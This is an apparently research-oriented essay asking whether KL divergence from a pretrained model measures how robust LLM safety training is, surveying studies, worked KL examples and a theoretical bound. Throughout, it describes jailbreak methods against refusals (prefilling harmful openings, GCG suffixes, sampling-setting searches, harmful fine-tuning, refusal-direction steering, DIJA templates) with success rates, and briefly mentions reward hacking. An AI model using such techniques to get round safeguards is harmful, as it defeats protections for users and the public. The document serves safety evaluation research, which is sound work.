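# Is divergence from the pretrained model a valid measure of how robust safety training is?

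## What divergence from the pretrained model measures, and what counts as robust

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, but people have found many ways around the refusals. They can disguise the request, write the first words of the model's answer for it, or, if they have their own copy of the model, train it to stop refusing. Researchers usually test how robust safety training is by trying such attacks and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully under a given attack.

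Since 2024 researchers have also used a measure that involves no attack. They compare the model after safety training (the aligned model) with the pretrained model it came from (the base model), and calculate how much their output probabilities differ at each token, a word or piece of a word, in a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the gap was concentrated in the first few tokens, and called this shallow alignment. Under deep alignment, its opposite, a model can return to refusing even after it has begun a harmful response. Other researchers have since treated a gap that stays large late into the response as a sign of deep alignment. *A2D* (2025), a study of models that can fill in tokens in any order, uses the gap to test whether alignment lasts through a whole response. *Inference-time Alignment in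 Continuous Space* (2025) takes large late values from a related comparison as evidence that its method aligns deeply. That inference needs defending, because a large gap shows that training changed the model a great deal but doesn't show that the change is hard to get round or undo.

Divergence is an appealing measure because attack success rates are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in one published comparison on a chat version of Llama 2, where an attack that varies the sampling settings scored 89% and an attack that optimises a string of characters scored 31%. The sampling attack had 392 tries at each request and submitted the most harmful-looking result, while the string attack had one try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries,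 so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Divergence doesn't depend on an attacker, a number of tries or a judgment about what was harmful. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can run the models over the same text and calculate divergence as a number or a curve.

### From pretraining to refusal

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on prompts paired with good responses, including refusals, to make each token of those responses more likely.

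Preference training follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the language model then trains to score well on

reward − β × (divergence from a reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, as *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) explains. The penalty is a compromise. According to *LAPO* (2026), holding the model too close to the reference makes it inherit the reference's weaknesses, while letting it drift too far invites reward hacking (high scores for bad responses) and broken formatting.

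So developers penalise divergence during training, and safety researchers then count a large divergence in the finished model's favour. These practices are compatible only because they use different reference models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference in the penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty usually limits only the changes made after instruction tuning. Distance from the base model also includes the changes from supervised fine-tuning, such as the chat format, the tone and the usual length of an answer.

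No single training step installs refusal. Preference training may even fail to do so, because users can prefer a harmful answer. *Suan* (2026) raises this problem, and some developers address it with a separate model of harm. Safety also doesn't increase steadily during training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. In training the ordinary chat version, supervised fine-tuning cut that rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the final model was at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Because the base model already avoided unsafe answers to most of the requests, distance from it is not simply distance from harm.

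### KL divergence

At every step of a response, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. This is its next-token distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such distributions, P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum is over all tokens x, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The result is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Tokens that are likely under P but unlikely under Q add the most.

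Suppose that only two tokens could open the response to a harmful request: "I", as in "I cannot", and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the base model 0.20 and 0.80. Then

KL(aligned ‖ base) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54 nats

KL(base ‖ aligned) = 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.99) + 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.01) ≈ 3.19 nats

The order matters, which is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though it is often called one. If we swap the two words, the base model mostly opens with "I" and the trained model almost always opens with "Sure". The divergence from the base model is still 1.54 nats, even though training has made the model worse, because KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse. Qi and colleagues call it a "neutral measure" that cannot by itself establish how deep safety goes. A small divergence does limit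 how differently two models can behave, but a large one doesn't show what the difference is.

A plot of the next-token divergence between aligned and base model at each position of a response is a divergence profile. The formula also applies to whole responses, with P(y) as the probability of a complete text y. Nobody can compute that version exactly for modern language models, because the sum runs over infinitely many texts, but it breaks up neatly. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm of the ratio between two models is therefore a sum with one term per token. Average that sum over responses sampled from P, and each term becomes the next-token divergence at its position:

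KL(P ‖ Q) over responses = average over y sampled from P of Σₜ KL( P(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ Q(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the prompt and y₍<t₎ the response before position t. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the derivation line by line. Researchers estimate the average from a limited number of samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, warn that the simplest estimate, the average log ratio, is noisy and can even be negative. They instead compute each next-token term exactly along the sampled text, which gives the same answer on average with no more variance than the simplest estimate.

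The condition that the text comes from P matters a good deal for safety, because a measure taken on the aligned model's own text barely reflects the situation an attacker would force the model into. In the earlier example, suppose that the two models agree on everything after "I" but differ by 5 nats on the token after "Sure". The aligned model writes "Sure" once in a hundred responses, so this difference adds only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 nats to the whole-response divergence. If both models are instead run over a fixed harmful answer that begins with "Sure", the second position shows the full 5 nats. A profile on fixed harmful text therefore covers the attacker's situation, but its terms no longer add up to the divergence between the two models' responses.

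### What a reported figure depends on

Two published divergence figures are comparable only if they have the same direction, prompts, source of text and reference model, and often they don't.

Papers differ in which direction of KL divergence they compute, and some use other measures. Qi and colleagues compute KL(aligned ‖ base). *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions, which would give 2.36 nats in the example above. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and cannot exceed 0.69 nats; the example would score 0.40. The same paper counts base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does in the same context. *Curriculum Learning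 for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes each token of an unsafe answer and subtracts its log-probability under the aligned model from its log-probability under an unaligned one. Unlike a divergence, this difference is signed, and a positive value means that the aligned model makes the unsafe token less likely. However, it covers only the tokens that appear in the answer.

The text used for the measurement varies just as much. Qi and colleagues scored their models on 330 harmful instructions with answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is unrelated to either model being compared. *A2D* used 150 harmful prompts with answers from the base model. The formatting of prompts matters too. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that safety scores fell across benchmarks when they removed the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, and left the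 request unchanged. A profile measured with the template may therefore not describe how the model behaves without it.

Readers are most likely to misunderstand the reference model, because "base" often means something other than a pretrained model. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it means a reasoning model before safety training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* compares the base model of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so its figures mix the effect of training with the difference between two releases. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* cites divergences of about 5 nats, and close to 8 at later positions, as evidence of depth. Those figures compare responses before and after the paper's own optimisation procedure and do not involve a pretrained model.

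"Divergence" can also mean the divergence between an aligned model and a later fine-tuned version of it, which Qi and colleagues also report, measured on the fine-tuned model's own responses. It needs the opposite interpretation, because divergence from the pretrained model measures how much training has changed the original, while this measures how far later training has moved the aligned model, and in a successful attack that movement is the damage. A claim that "large KL" is good or bad for safety therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which two models are being compared.

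### Robust against what

A prefilling attack sets the opening tokens of the response and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this, and some commercial interfaces allow it. When Qi and colleagues prefilled more and more of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on aligned Llama 2 and Gemma models rose from near zero to above 50%. A robust model would keep refusing as the prefill grows.

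Adversarial prompts alter the request without editing the response. The best-known automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin its response with words such as "Sure, here is". Some attackers instead spread the request over several innocent-looking messages.

An attacker can change the sampling settings, which control how the model's probabilities are turned into text. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, and other settings widen the range of tokens the model may pick. The attacker then draws many responses and keeps the most harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated this attack on two Llama 2 chat models and found that a single draw succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 draws rose with temperature.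 Resistance to this attack depends mostly on how rare harmful responses are for each request and how many draws the attacker can make.

Fine-tuning attacks change the model itself through further training, which removes safety behaviour by design or as a side effect. Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% using 100 harmful examples and six training steps. Enough training will remove the safety behaviour of almost any open model, so it is more useful to ask how much data and computation the attacker needs.

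An attacker with the weights can also edit the model without training it, either by changing the weights or by adding to or subtracting from its internal activations as it runs. A common target is the refusal direction, a direction in those activations whose strength correlates with refusing. Models differ in how well they resist such steering, too. In *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), Qwen 2.5 resisted it better than Llama 3.1.

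A model can withstand one of these attacks and fail another, so a single robustness score would hide the difference. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, which cut the success rate of a five-token prefilling attack from 42.1% to 2.8%, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying. Changing the sampling settings almost never turned a refusal into compliance. But when the researchers forced a refusal and then prefilled the start of a harmful reply, the models became less safe as the prefill lengthened. On Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, the benefit of training had largely disappeared at the longer lengths.

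### What would make the measure valid

Chouldechova and colleagues use "measurement validity" in its social-science sense, meaning how well an instrument measures what it purports to measure. Their example of failure is a safety test that flags any response containing the word "hibiscus". This test is precise but useless for measuring safety. Divergence is also precise, but it would have to pass three tests to be a valid measure of robustness.

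If divergence from the pretrained model is a valid measure of robustness, it should predict attack success on new models. Comparing one model before and after training cannot show this, since training changes many things at once. The relation would have to hold across model families and training methods, for each kind of attack separately, and on models that weren't used to find it. Measured attack success can also differ between equally vulnerable systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are both vulnerable at a rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

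The measure also should not rise for reasons unrelated to safety, but there is already reason to worry that it does. Latif and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. One of these versions gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Latif and colleagues did not measure divergence, but however far this version had moved from the base model, it had become less safe. Lambert adds that different training methods produce very different amounts of divergence, and that a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model.

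Response format is a subtler confounder. Ma and colleagues compared a starting model with two other versions of it, one trained with their decision format and one only prompted to use it. Both versions diverged sharply from the starting model at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout. The divergence between the trained and prompted versions peaked around the written decision and then faded. A prompt about format was therefore enough to produce the sustained gap that other researchers interpret as a sign of deep safety training. On Llama 3.1, the two prompts they tried raised the average share of safe responses only from 59.9% to 60.5% and 66.3%, while training raised it above 90%. The prompts had more effect on Qwen3-8B, raising the share from 46.1% to about 71%. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the result does not carry over directly to distance from a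 pretrained model. It does show why a study needs an unaligned control, meaning a model trained to use the same response format as the aligned model but without its safety behaviour. Ma and colleagues' prompted version approximates such a control without further training.

Finally, raising the divergence should itself make a model more robust. This is the hardest condition to test, because training a model to recover from harmful openings also increases the late divergence. Any better resistance to prefilling could come entirely from the recovery training, with divergence as a by-product. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to raise the divergence by the same amount without recovery training and see whether attacks still fail more often. The answer matters most if developers begin to train for divergence. Lambert cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once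 it becomes a target, and divergence would be easy to raise without improving robustness. For example, a model trained to answer everything in verse would diverge greatly from its base model at every token.

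## Where aligned models differ from their base models

Qi and colleagues measured, token by token, how far two aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, diverge from their pretrained models on harmful answers. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse. In both pairs, once the first few tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the pretrained model did.

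A model with this profile can still look very safe. Because the probabilities of an answer's tokens multiply, training can make a harmful answer almost impossible by suppressing only its first token. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, but gives the rest a probability of one once that token is in place. Such a model never produces the answer when it writes freely, but it completes the answer whenever someone else supplies the first token.

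### How much the opening decides

Qi and colleagues tested two predictions that follow if the safety of current models lies mostly in the opening of a response. A pretrained model should look safe when it is given the start of a refusal to continue, and an aligned model should look unsafe when it is given the start of a harmful answer.

The aligned models' refusals were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers started the pretrained models' responses with openings like these and let the models continue. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

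| Opening fixed in advance | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When the pretrained Llama model's responses were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful requests it answered fell from two thirds to about one in fifty. Openings that committed the model more firmly to refusing worked better, since a helpful answer can still follow "I apologize" but can hardly follow "I apologize, but I cannot". This worked without safety training because models learn in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

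So a change to the opening is enough to make a model refuse most direct requests. But safety training must also have somewhat changed how models continue a refusal, because the aligned models gave no harmful responses after any of these prefixes, while the base models gave some after every one.

The prefilling attack is the reverse test. Its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% with no prefilled tokens to 42.1% with 5, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, then fell to 48.2% with 80 and 47.9% with 160.

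Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, where the divergence is also concentrated. This match is the paper's best observational evidence that the divergence profile tracks something an attacker can use. The match is looser further into the response, where divergence is low but the two models still comply at different rates. Even with 160 harmful tokens in place, about half of the aligned model's responses did not reach the harmful grade, whereas the pretrained model reached it on 68.6% of requests with no prefilling. One possible reason is that small differences at each token add up over several hundred tokens, so divergence that looks close to zero on a plot can still affect the final response.

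### Profiles of other kinds of model

*A2D* found a similar profile in diffusion language models, which start with a response made up entirely of blanks and can fill them in any order over many steps. The study compared two aligned models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, with the pretrained LLaDA model, and filled in the harmful answers token by token, either left to right, by the model's confidence, or at random. In all three orders, the divergence was high at the earliest steps and then fell quickly.

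The random order is the most informative because the first token filled in can come from anywhere in the answer, so the high early values can't all be due to a stock opening such as "I cannot". In these models the divergence seems to depend on how much of the harmful answer is already visible, regardless of its position. An attacker can therefore also place harmful text anywhere. The DIJA attack, which gives the model a harmful template with blanks to complete, succeeded on 82.9% of requests to LLaDA-Instruct and 82.7% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, compared with 14.6% and 12.7% when the researchers simply asked. A third model, Dream, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests but to 84.4% under DIJA. *A2D* doesn't report a divergence profile for Dream, so it isn't known whether Dream's lower rate of harmful answers to plain requests went with a larger divergence.

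The same shape also appears in models whose safety has deteriorated. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmless telecommunications material. The share of unsafe responses to TeleHarm, their set of 125 harmful requests about communication networks, rose from 5.5% to between 16% and 22%. All three models still diverged strongly from the pretrained model over the first few tokens and then quickly converged with it. Djuhera and colleagues treat these profiles as token-level proof that the fine-tuning degraded safety. But Llama-2-7B-Chat has a profile of the same shape, and it gave no harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' test until they prefilled its responses. The shape alone therefore can't reveal whether a model's safety has deteriorated.

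Sun and colleagues report a different pattern of divergence in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained such models to assess a request, identify harmful intent, justify a decision, refuse, and redirect the user to something safe. The trained model's divergence from the same model before safety training stayed high throughout on safety data and low on general data. They interpret this as deep alignment.

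The general data is a useful check, because a model that had only picked up a new tone would diverge on both kinds of text. But the model may instead have learned a long fixed template for harmful requests. A five-part assessment takes up many tokens, and a model that tends to produce one will keep diverging from a model that doesn't. The study's jailbreak benchmarks don't rule this out, because they reword the harmful request but let the model write the opening of its response. A prefilling attack, which supplies that opening, would more directly test the depth that the profile is meant to show.

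Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, compared safe and unsafe responses from the same model. They trained small chat models on safety reasoning written by stronger reasoning models, a method called deliberative alignment. For each response from a trained model, they calculated the average divergence from the same chat model before this training. Unsafe responses had lower averages than safe ones, so they attributed the unsafe behaviour to the original model. Their plot covers one model with half a billion parameters on one collection of jailbreak prompts, and they acknowledge that "inherent noise prevents a clear modal separation" between the two groups.

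They also sampled eight responses to each request and chose among them, favouring those that diverged more from the original model. Averaged across their models, this cut attack success by 19.1%, 17.0% and 31.9% on three safety benchmarks compared with taking a single response. Choosing at random made almost no difference, so divergence carried some information about which responses were safe. However, the same rule reduced performance by 29.8% on mathematics problems and by 36.4% on a test of general knowledge. It seems to favour every kind of departure from the original model, including departures from correct answers.

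This result is about individual responses and doesn't extend to whole models. Even if a model's least safe responses are the ones closest to its base model, models that have diverged further overall may be no harder to attack.

### What else changes the divergence

Some of the fall in divergence after the first few tokens is unrelated to safety. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between aligned and base models fade as a response gets longer, in settings where safety wasn't at issue. This is expected, because a longer text leaves fewer plausible continuations, and both models learned much the same ones in their shared pretraining. A profile of divergence on harmful text therefore needs a matching profile on harmless text to show how much of the fall is specific to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*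 makes this kind of comparison on its mismatched pair of Llama models. It finds more base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts than in benign ones at every position, although these include tokens of style and structure as well as harmful content.

Position is also correlated with vocabulary. Words such as "Sure" and "Step" tend to come early in an answer, so a high average divergence at the first position might reflect the position or the words found there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* separates the two by calculating the divergence expected for each common token from the positions where it appears, then subtracting this from the token's actual average. If a token averages 3 nats and its positions average 2, the remaining 1 nat is attributed to the token itself. The paper applies this to a model with and without extra context in its prompt,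 but the calculation would work equally well for an aligned model and its base.

The training method also affects divergence, even on harmless text. *RAISED* (2026) studies defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. It measured the divergence between a model and several further-trained versions of it, in both directions, on the original model's answers to harmless questions. Self-distillation, in which a version of the model acts as its own teacher, gave a divergence of 0.0010 each way. Supervised fine-tuning gave 44 times as much in one direction and 55 times as much in the other, and DPO gave about 30 times as much in both. Further training with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO increased the divergence. A comparison between models with different training histories could therefore show large differences in divergence that are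 unrelated to how the models handle harmful requests.

Response format can have a larger effect than any of these, as Ma and colleagues' comparison of trained, prompted and starting models suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the prompted version has the same weights as the starting chat model and differs only in having a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. This prompt requires the model to begin every reply with one line about the user's intent and another giving its decision to comply or refuse. The trained version uses the same system prompt and has also had reinforcement learning.

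The prompted version that Ma and colleagues call "unaligned" keeps whatever safety training the chat model had, so it is not a true unaligned control. It is still a good test of how format affects the measure, because both versions have the same weights and any divergence between them must come from the prompt.

All three versions were scored on the same text, which was the starting model's own reply to the last message of an attack conversation. That reply has no line about intent. At the first token, the prompted and trained versions expect the word "Intent", while the starting model expects the beginning of an answer. Suppose that they give "Intent" a probability of 0.98, that the starting model gives it 0.0001, and that the remaining tokens keep the same relative proportions. The divergence is then

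0.98 · ln(0.98/0.0001) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.9999) ≈ 8.9 nats

In the earlier example, a model that went from mostly complying to almost always refusing diverged by only 1.54 nats. A label at the top of the reply can produce nearly six times as much divergence as a real change in safety. The gap may last because the text never includes the two lines the system prompt asked for, so the versions with that prompt are still continuing a reply in the wrong format.

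This set-up also casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' interpretation of the peak in divergence between the trained and prompted versions as a sign that training acts through the written decision. The text they scored contains no decision. They took the decision's position from the models' own responses, and in the scored text that position holds an ordinary word from a reply in another format. Their experiments overwriting the decision and watching the reply change are better evidence that training acts through the decision.

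With a true unaligned control, researchers could separate the effect of format from the rest. The log ratio between two models can always be split by putting a third model in between, which gives

KL(aligned ‖ base) = KL(aligned ‖ control) + average of ln( control / base )

where the average is over tokens drawn from the aligned model. The first term on the right measures how the aligned model differs from a model with the same format and no safety behaviour. The second is the part of the move away from the base model that the control shares. In the "Intent" example, an aligned model and a control that both expect the label would agree with each other. The first term would be zero, and the whole 8.9 nats would fall into the second.

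Models close to such a control already exist. Djuhera and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, whose developers further pretrained a Llama 3 model on telecommunications text and then taught it to chat using a dataset with no explicit safety examples. The telecom model gave unsafe responses to 78.2% of the requests in DirectHarm, a general benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the original chat model. Measuring the telecom model's divergence from its version before chat training would give a rough idea of how much ordinary chat training contributes to a profile. However, Djuhera and colleagues profiled only the three models they fine-tuned themselves.

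### Divergence and attack success across models

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that correlates divergence with attack success across a large set of models. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) has the closest aim. It tests several training methods against prefilling attacks of 3 to 25 tokens, then analyses divergence from the baseline model to look for variables "correlated with robustness gain". But it compares training methods, and a link found this way might not hold across models built independently by different developers.

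Djuhera and colleagues' three fine-tuned models allow a very small comparison of divergence and safety. The model fine-tuned on TSpecLLM, the smallest dataset, diverged most from the pretrained model, followed by those fine-tuned on TeleQnA and TeleData. Their rates of unsafe responses on DirectHarm were 17.5%, 18.2% and 27.0% respectively, and HEx-PHI gave the same ranking. Greater divergence therefore went with greater safety, as supporters of the measure would predict. But the datasets ranged from 80 examples to 600,000, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the smallest one left its model closer to the original chat model. The amount of fine-tuning could explain both the divergence and the safety. The benchmarks also consisted of plain harmful requests, so the ranking is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

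A few other models have both a published profile and a prefilling result:

| Model | Compared with | Late divergence | Result of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Pretrained model | Low | 57.0% success with 40 tokens |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned (Qi and colleagues) | Pretrained model | Low | Over 50% success |
| LLaDA-Instruct (*A2D*) | Pretrained model | Low | 69.6% success |
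| LLaDA-1.5 (*A2D*) | Pretrained model | Low | 67.7% success |
| LLaDA-1.5 after further safety training (*A2D*) | Pretrained model | High | 3.8% success |
| Chat model prompted to state a decision (Ma and colleagues) | Same model without the prompt | High | A few tokens removed most of the safety |

All four models with low late divergence were easy to attack by prefilling. Of the two with high late divergence, the retrained LLaDA-1.5 resisted the attack, but Ma and colleagues' prompted model complied after a few tokens of a harmful reply, even though the researchers had first forced it to write that it would refuse. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because its reference is a chat model and its divergence comes from a prompt. Still, the table suggests that low late divergence is a reasonable warning sign, though high late divergence is only weak evidence of robustness.

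The one success in the table is also hard to interpret because, as with recovery training, the robustness and the divergence came from the same change. *A2D* trained LLaDA-1.5 to produce an end-of-text token wherever harmful content appeared. This cuts the harmful answer short and makes the model's predictions very different from the pretrained model's at every step. Adding more models with this kind of training would strengthen a correlation between divergence and robustness without showing that divergence predicts robustness by itself.

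A better test would need models that vary in robustness for many reasons, and some of the data already exist. *A2D* reports attack results for 15 models (three diffusion models and four retrained versions of each) but shows profiles for only three of them. The missing profile of LLaDA-Instruct retrained with VRPO, a form of preference training, would be especially useful. VRPO cut the success of prefilling on that model from 69.6% to 9.0%, yet DIJA still succeeded on 45.0% of requests. If the retrained model's late divergence is high, it would have predicted the model's resistance to prefilling but not its weakness to DIJA. If it is low, a model can resist prefilling without much late divergence, and low values are a less reliable warning than the table suggests.

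Many aligned models share a divergence profile and a weakness to prefilling, but observation alone can't show that one causes the other. These models also have other things in common, including chat training and a shortage of training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. That shortage alone could keep a model's later predictions close to the base model's and leave it unable to recover from a harmful opening.

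## What divergence can guarantee in theory

Training can't make a model much more likely to refuse without producing some minimum KL divergence from its base model. This follows from the definition of KL divergence, so it holds for every model, whereas a measured correlation between divergence and robustness may hold only for the models tested. But a model can diverge much more than this minimum without becoming any more likely to refuse.

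### How much refusal a given divergence allows

Suppose a response has begun harmfully and the model is about to choose the next token. Divide the vocabulary into tokens that start a refusal and all the others. If the base model gives the refusal tokens a total probability of q and the aligned model gives them p, then

KL(aligned ‖ base) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the divergence between the models when we record only whether they refuse. Ignoring every other difference can't increase the divergence, so the full value is at least this large. The full value also splits exactly into three terms:

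KL(aligned ‖ base) = refusal part + p · KL(among refusal tokens) + (1 − p) · KL(among other tokens)

The refusal term is the bound above. The other two terms measure how differently the models distribute probability within each group, and they are never negative.

If the base model has a 1% chance of turning to a refusal, a divergence of 0.5 nats lets the aligned model reach about 22% at most. Reaching 90% takes at least 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82 nats. Both limits depend heavily on where the base model starts:

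| Base model's chance of refusing | Highest chance that 0.5 nats allows | Divergence needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 50% | 1.76 nats |
| 1% | about 22% | 3.82 nats |
| 0.1% | about 13% | 5.89 nats |
| 0.0001% | about 5% | 12.11 nats |

A small divergence therefore limits how much safety training can have added at that position, so a low value late in a response is a reasonable warning sign. The model may still be safe there, because the base model may already refuse. The bound also holds for whole responses and for averages over many requests, where a large safety gain can require very little divergence. Latif and colleagues measured a fall in OLMo 3's unsafe answers from 39.0% to 3.0%, which requires only about 0.37 nats per response.

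The converse fails because the other two terms can be large while the refusal part is zero. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model gives one set of dangerous instructions a probability of 0.98, a second set 0.01 and a refusal 0.01. Training swaps the two sets of instructions and leaves the refusal at 0.01. The divergence is

0.98 · ln(0.98/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.98) ≈ 4.45 nats

This is more than the 3.82 nats that could have raised the chance of refusal to 90%, yet the model is exactly as likely to refuse as before. In a milder example from practice, Ma and colleagues' prompted models stayed far from their starting models, sometimes with hardly any gain in safety. A researcher could avoid the problem by reporting only the refusal part, but that requires knowing p and q, and anyone who knows those can report how often each model recovers instead.

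The lower bound applies to one position at a time, and small differences add up over a long response. Suppose that at every token the base model has a 1% chance of turning to a refusal and the aligned model has a 5.5% chance. This difference adds about 0.05 nats per token to the divergence, which would look like zero on a plot that starts at several nats. Over 50 tokens, though, the aligned model turns to a refusal with probability 1 − 0.945⁵⁰ ≈ 94%, compared with 39% for the base model. If the difference added 0.5 nats per token, roughly the late-position value that some training experiments report, the aligned model would have a 22% chance of turning to a refusal at each token and a 92% chance within ten tokens. These figures assume that the model keeps to a refusal once it starts, and that the base model's chance stays at 1% however far the harmful answer has gone. The second assumption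 is probably generous. Even so, low divergence at late positions doesn't prove that a model can't recover.

### Why standard training mostly changes the opening

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the usual divergence profile from the objective that preference training pursues. The model minimises

λ · (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base)

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response and λ sets how heavily harm counts. This is the familiar trade-off between reward and divergence, with harm in place of reward. Young takes the pretrained model as the reference. With the more usual instruction-tuned reference, the results don't cover whatever supervised fine-tuning changed beforehand.

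The argument starts from the fact that expected harm is a martingale, meaning that as a response grows, the expected next value always equals the current value. This is true for any model and any harm score. In the earlier example, the base model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and with "I" 20% of the time. Suppose that every response beginning with "Sure" is harmful and every response beginning with "I" is a refusal. Expected harm is 0.8 before the model writes anything. After the first word it becomes either 1 or 0, and the probability-weighted average of these values is again 0.8.

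Young defines the harm information at a position, Iₜ, as the average squared change in expected harm there. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 at the first token and zero at every later one. The sum of harm information over all positions equals the total variance of harm, so it shows which tokens determine how harmful the output is.

The next step finds the gradient of expected harm, the direction in which training adjusts the weights:

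gradient = Σₜ average over y₍<t₎ of Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎) )

Here hₜ is the expected harm after token t, and ∇ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎) is the direction in weight space that makes that token more likely. Only the change in expected harm at token t contributes to the covariance, because earlier changes are already fixed when the model samples that token and later changes average out to zero. The covariance is therefore large when the possible next tokens lead to different amounts of harm, and zero when they all lead to the same amount.

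If the first k tokens settle whether a response is harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so positions after k contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Later tokens that still matter slightly contribute little, because the gradient at position t is at most a constant times √Iₜ, where Iₜ is the harm information at that position. If harm information falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, this bound falls by a factor of 40.

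The formula also implies that the later signal weakens as training succeeds, because the average is over text the model writes itself. Even if some responses beginning with "Sure" could still turn into refusals, a model that begins one response in a hundred that way can learn from such cases only that often. An attacker who supplies "Sure" therefore puts the model in a situation it rarely encountered late in training.

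Young then works out how far the model has moved when harm and divergence balance. A small move in the weights reduces harm in proportion to its size but increases divergence in proportion to the square of its size. The best move is therefore proportional to λ times the gradient, and the resulting divergence at position t is at most of order λ²Iₜ. Young describes this as divergence tracking harm information, but the proof gives only an upper bound. Divergence must be low where harm information is low, but it can also be low where harm information is high.

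### How far Young's assumptions hold

The ceiling assumes that λ is small, but it probably isn't in effective safety training. In the example, cutting the probability of "Sure" from 0.80 to 0.01 takes a λ of about 6. At that value, the approximation behind the ceiling predicts a divergence of 2.86 nats at the first token, but the true divergence is 1.54 nats.

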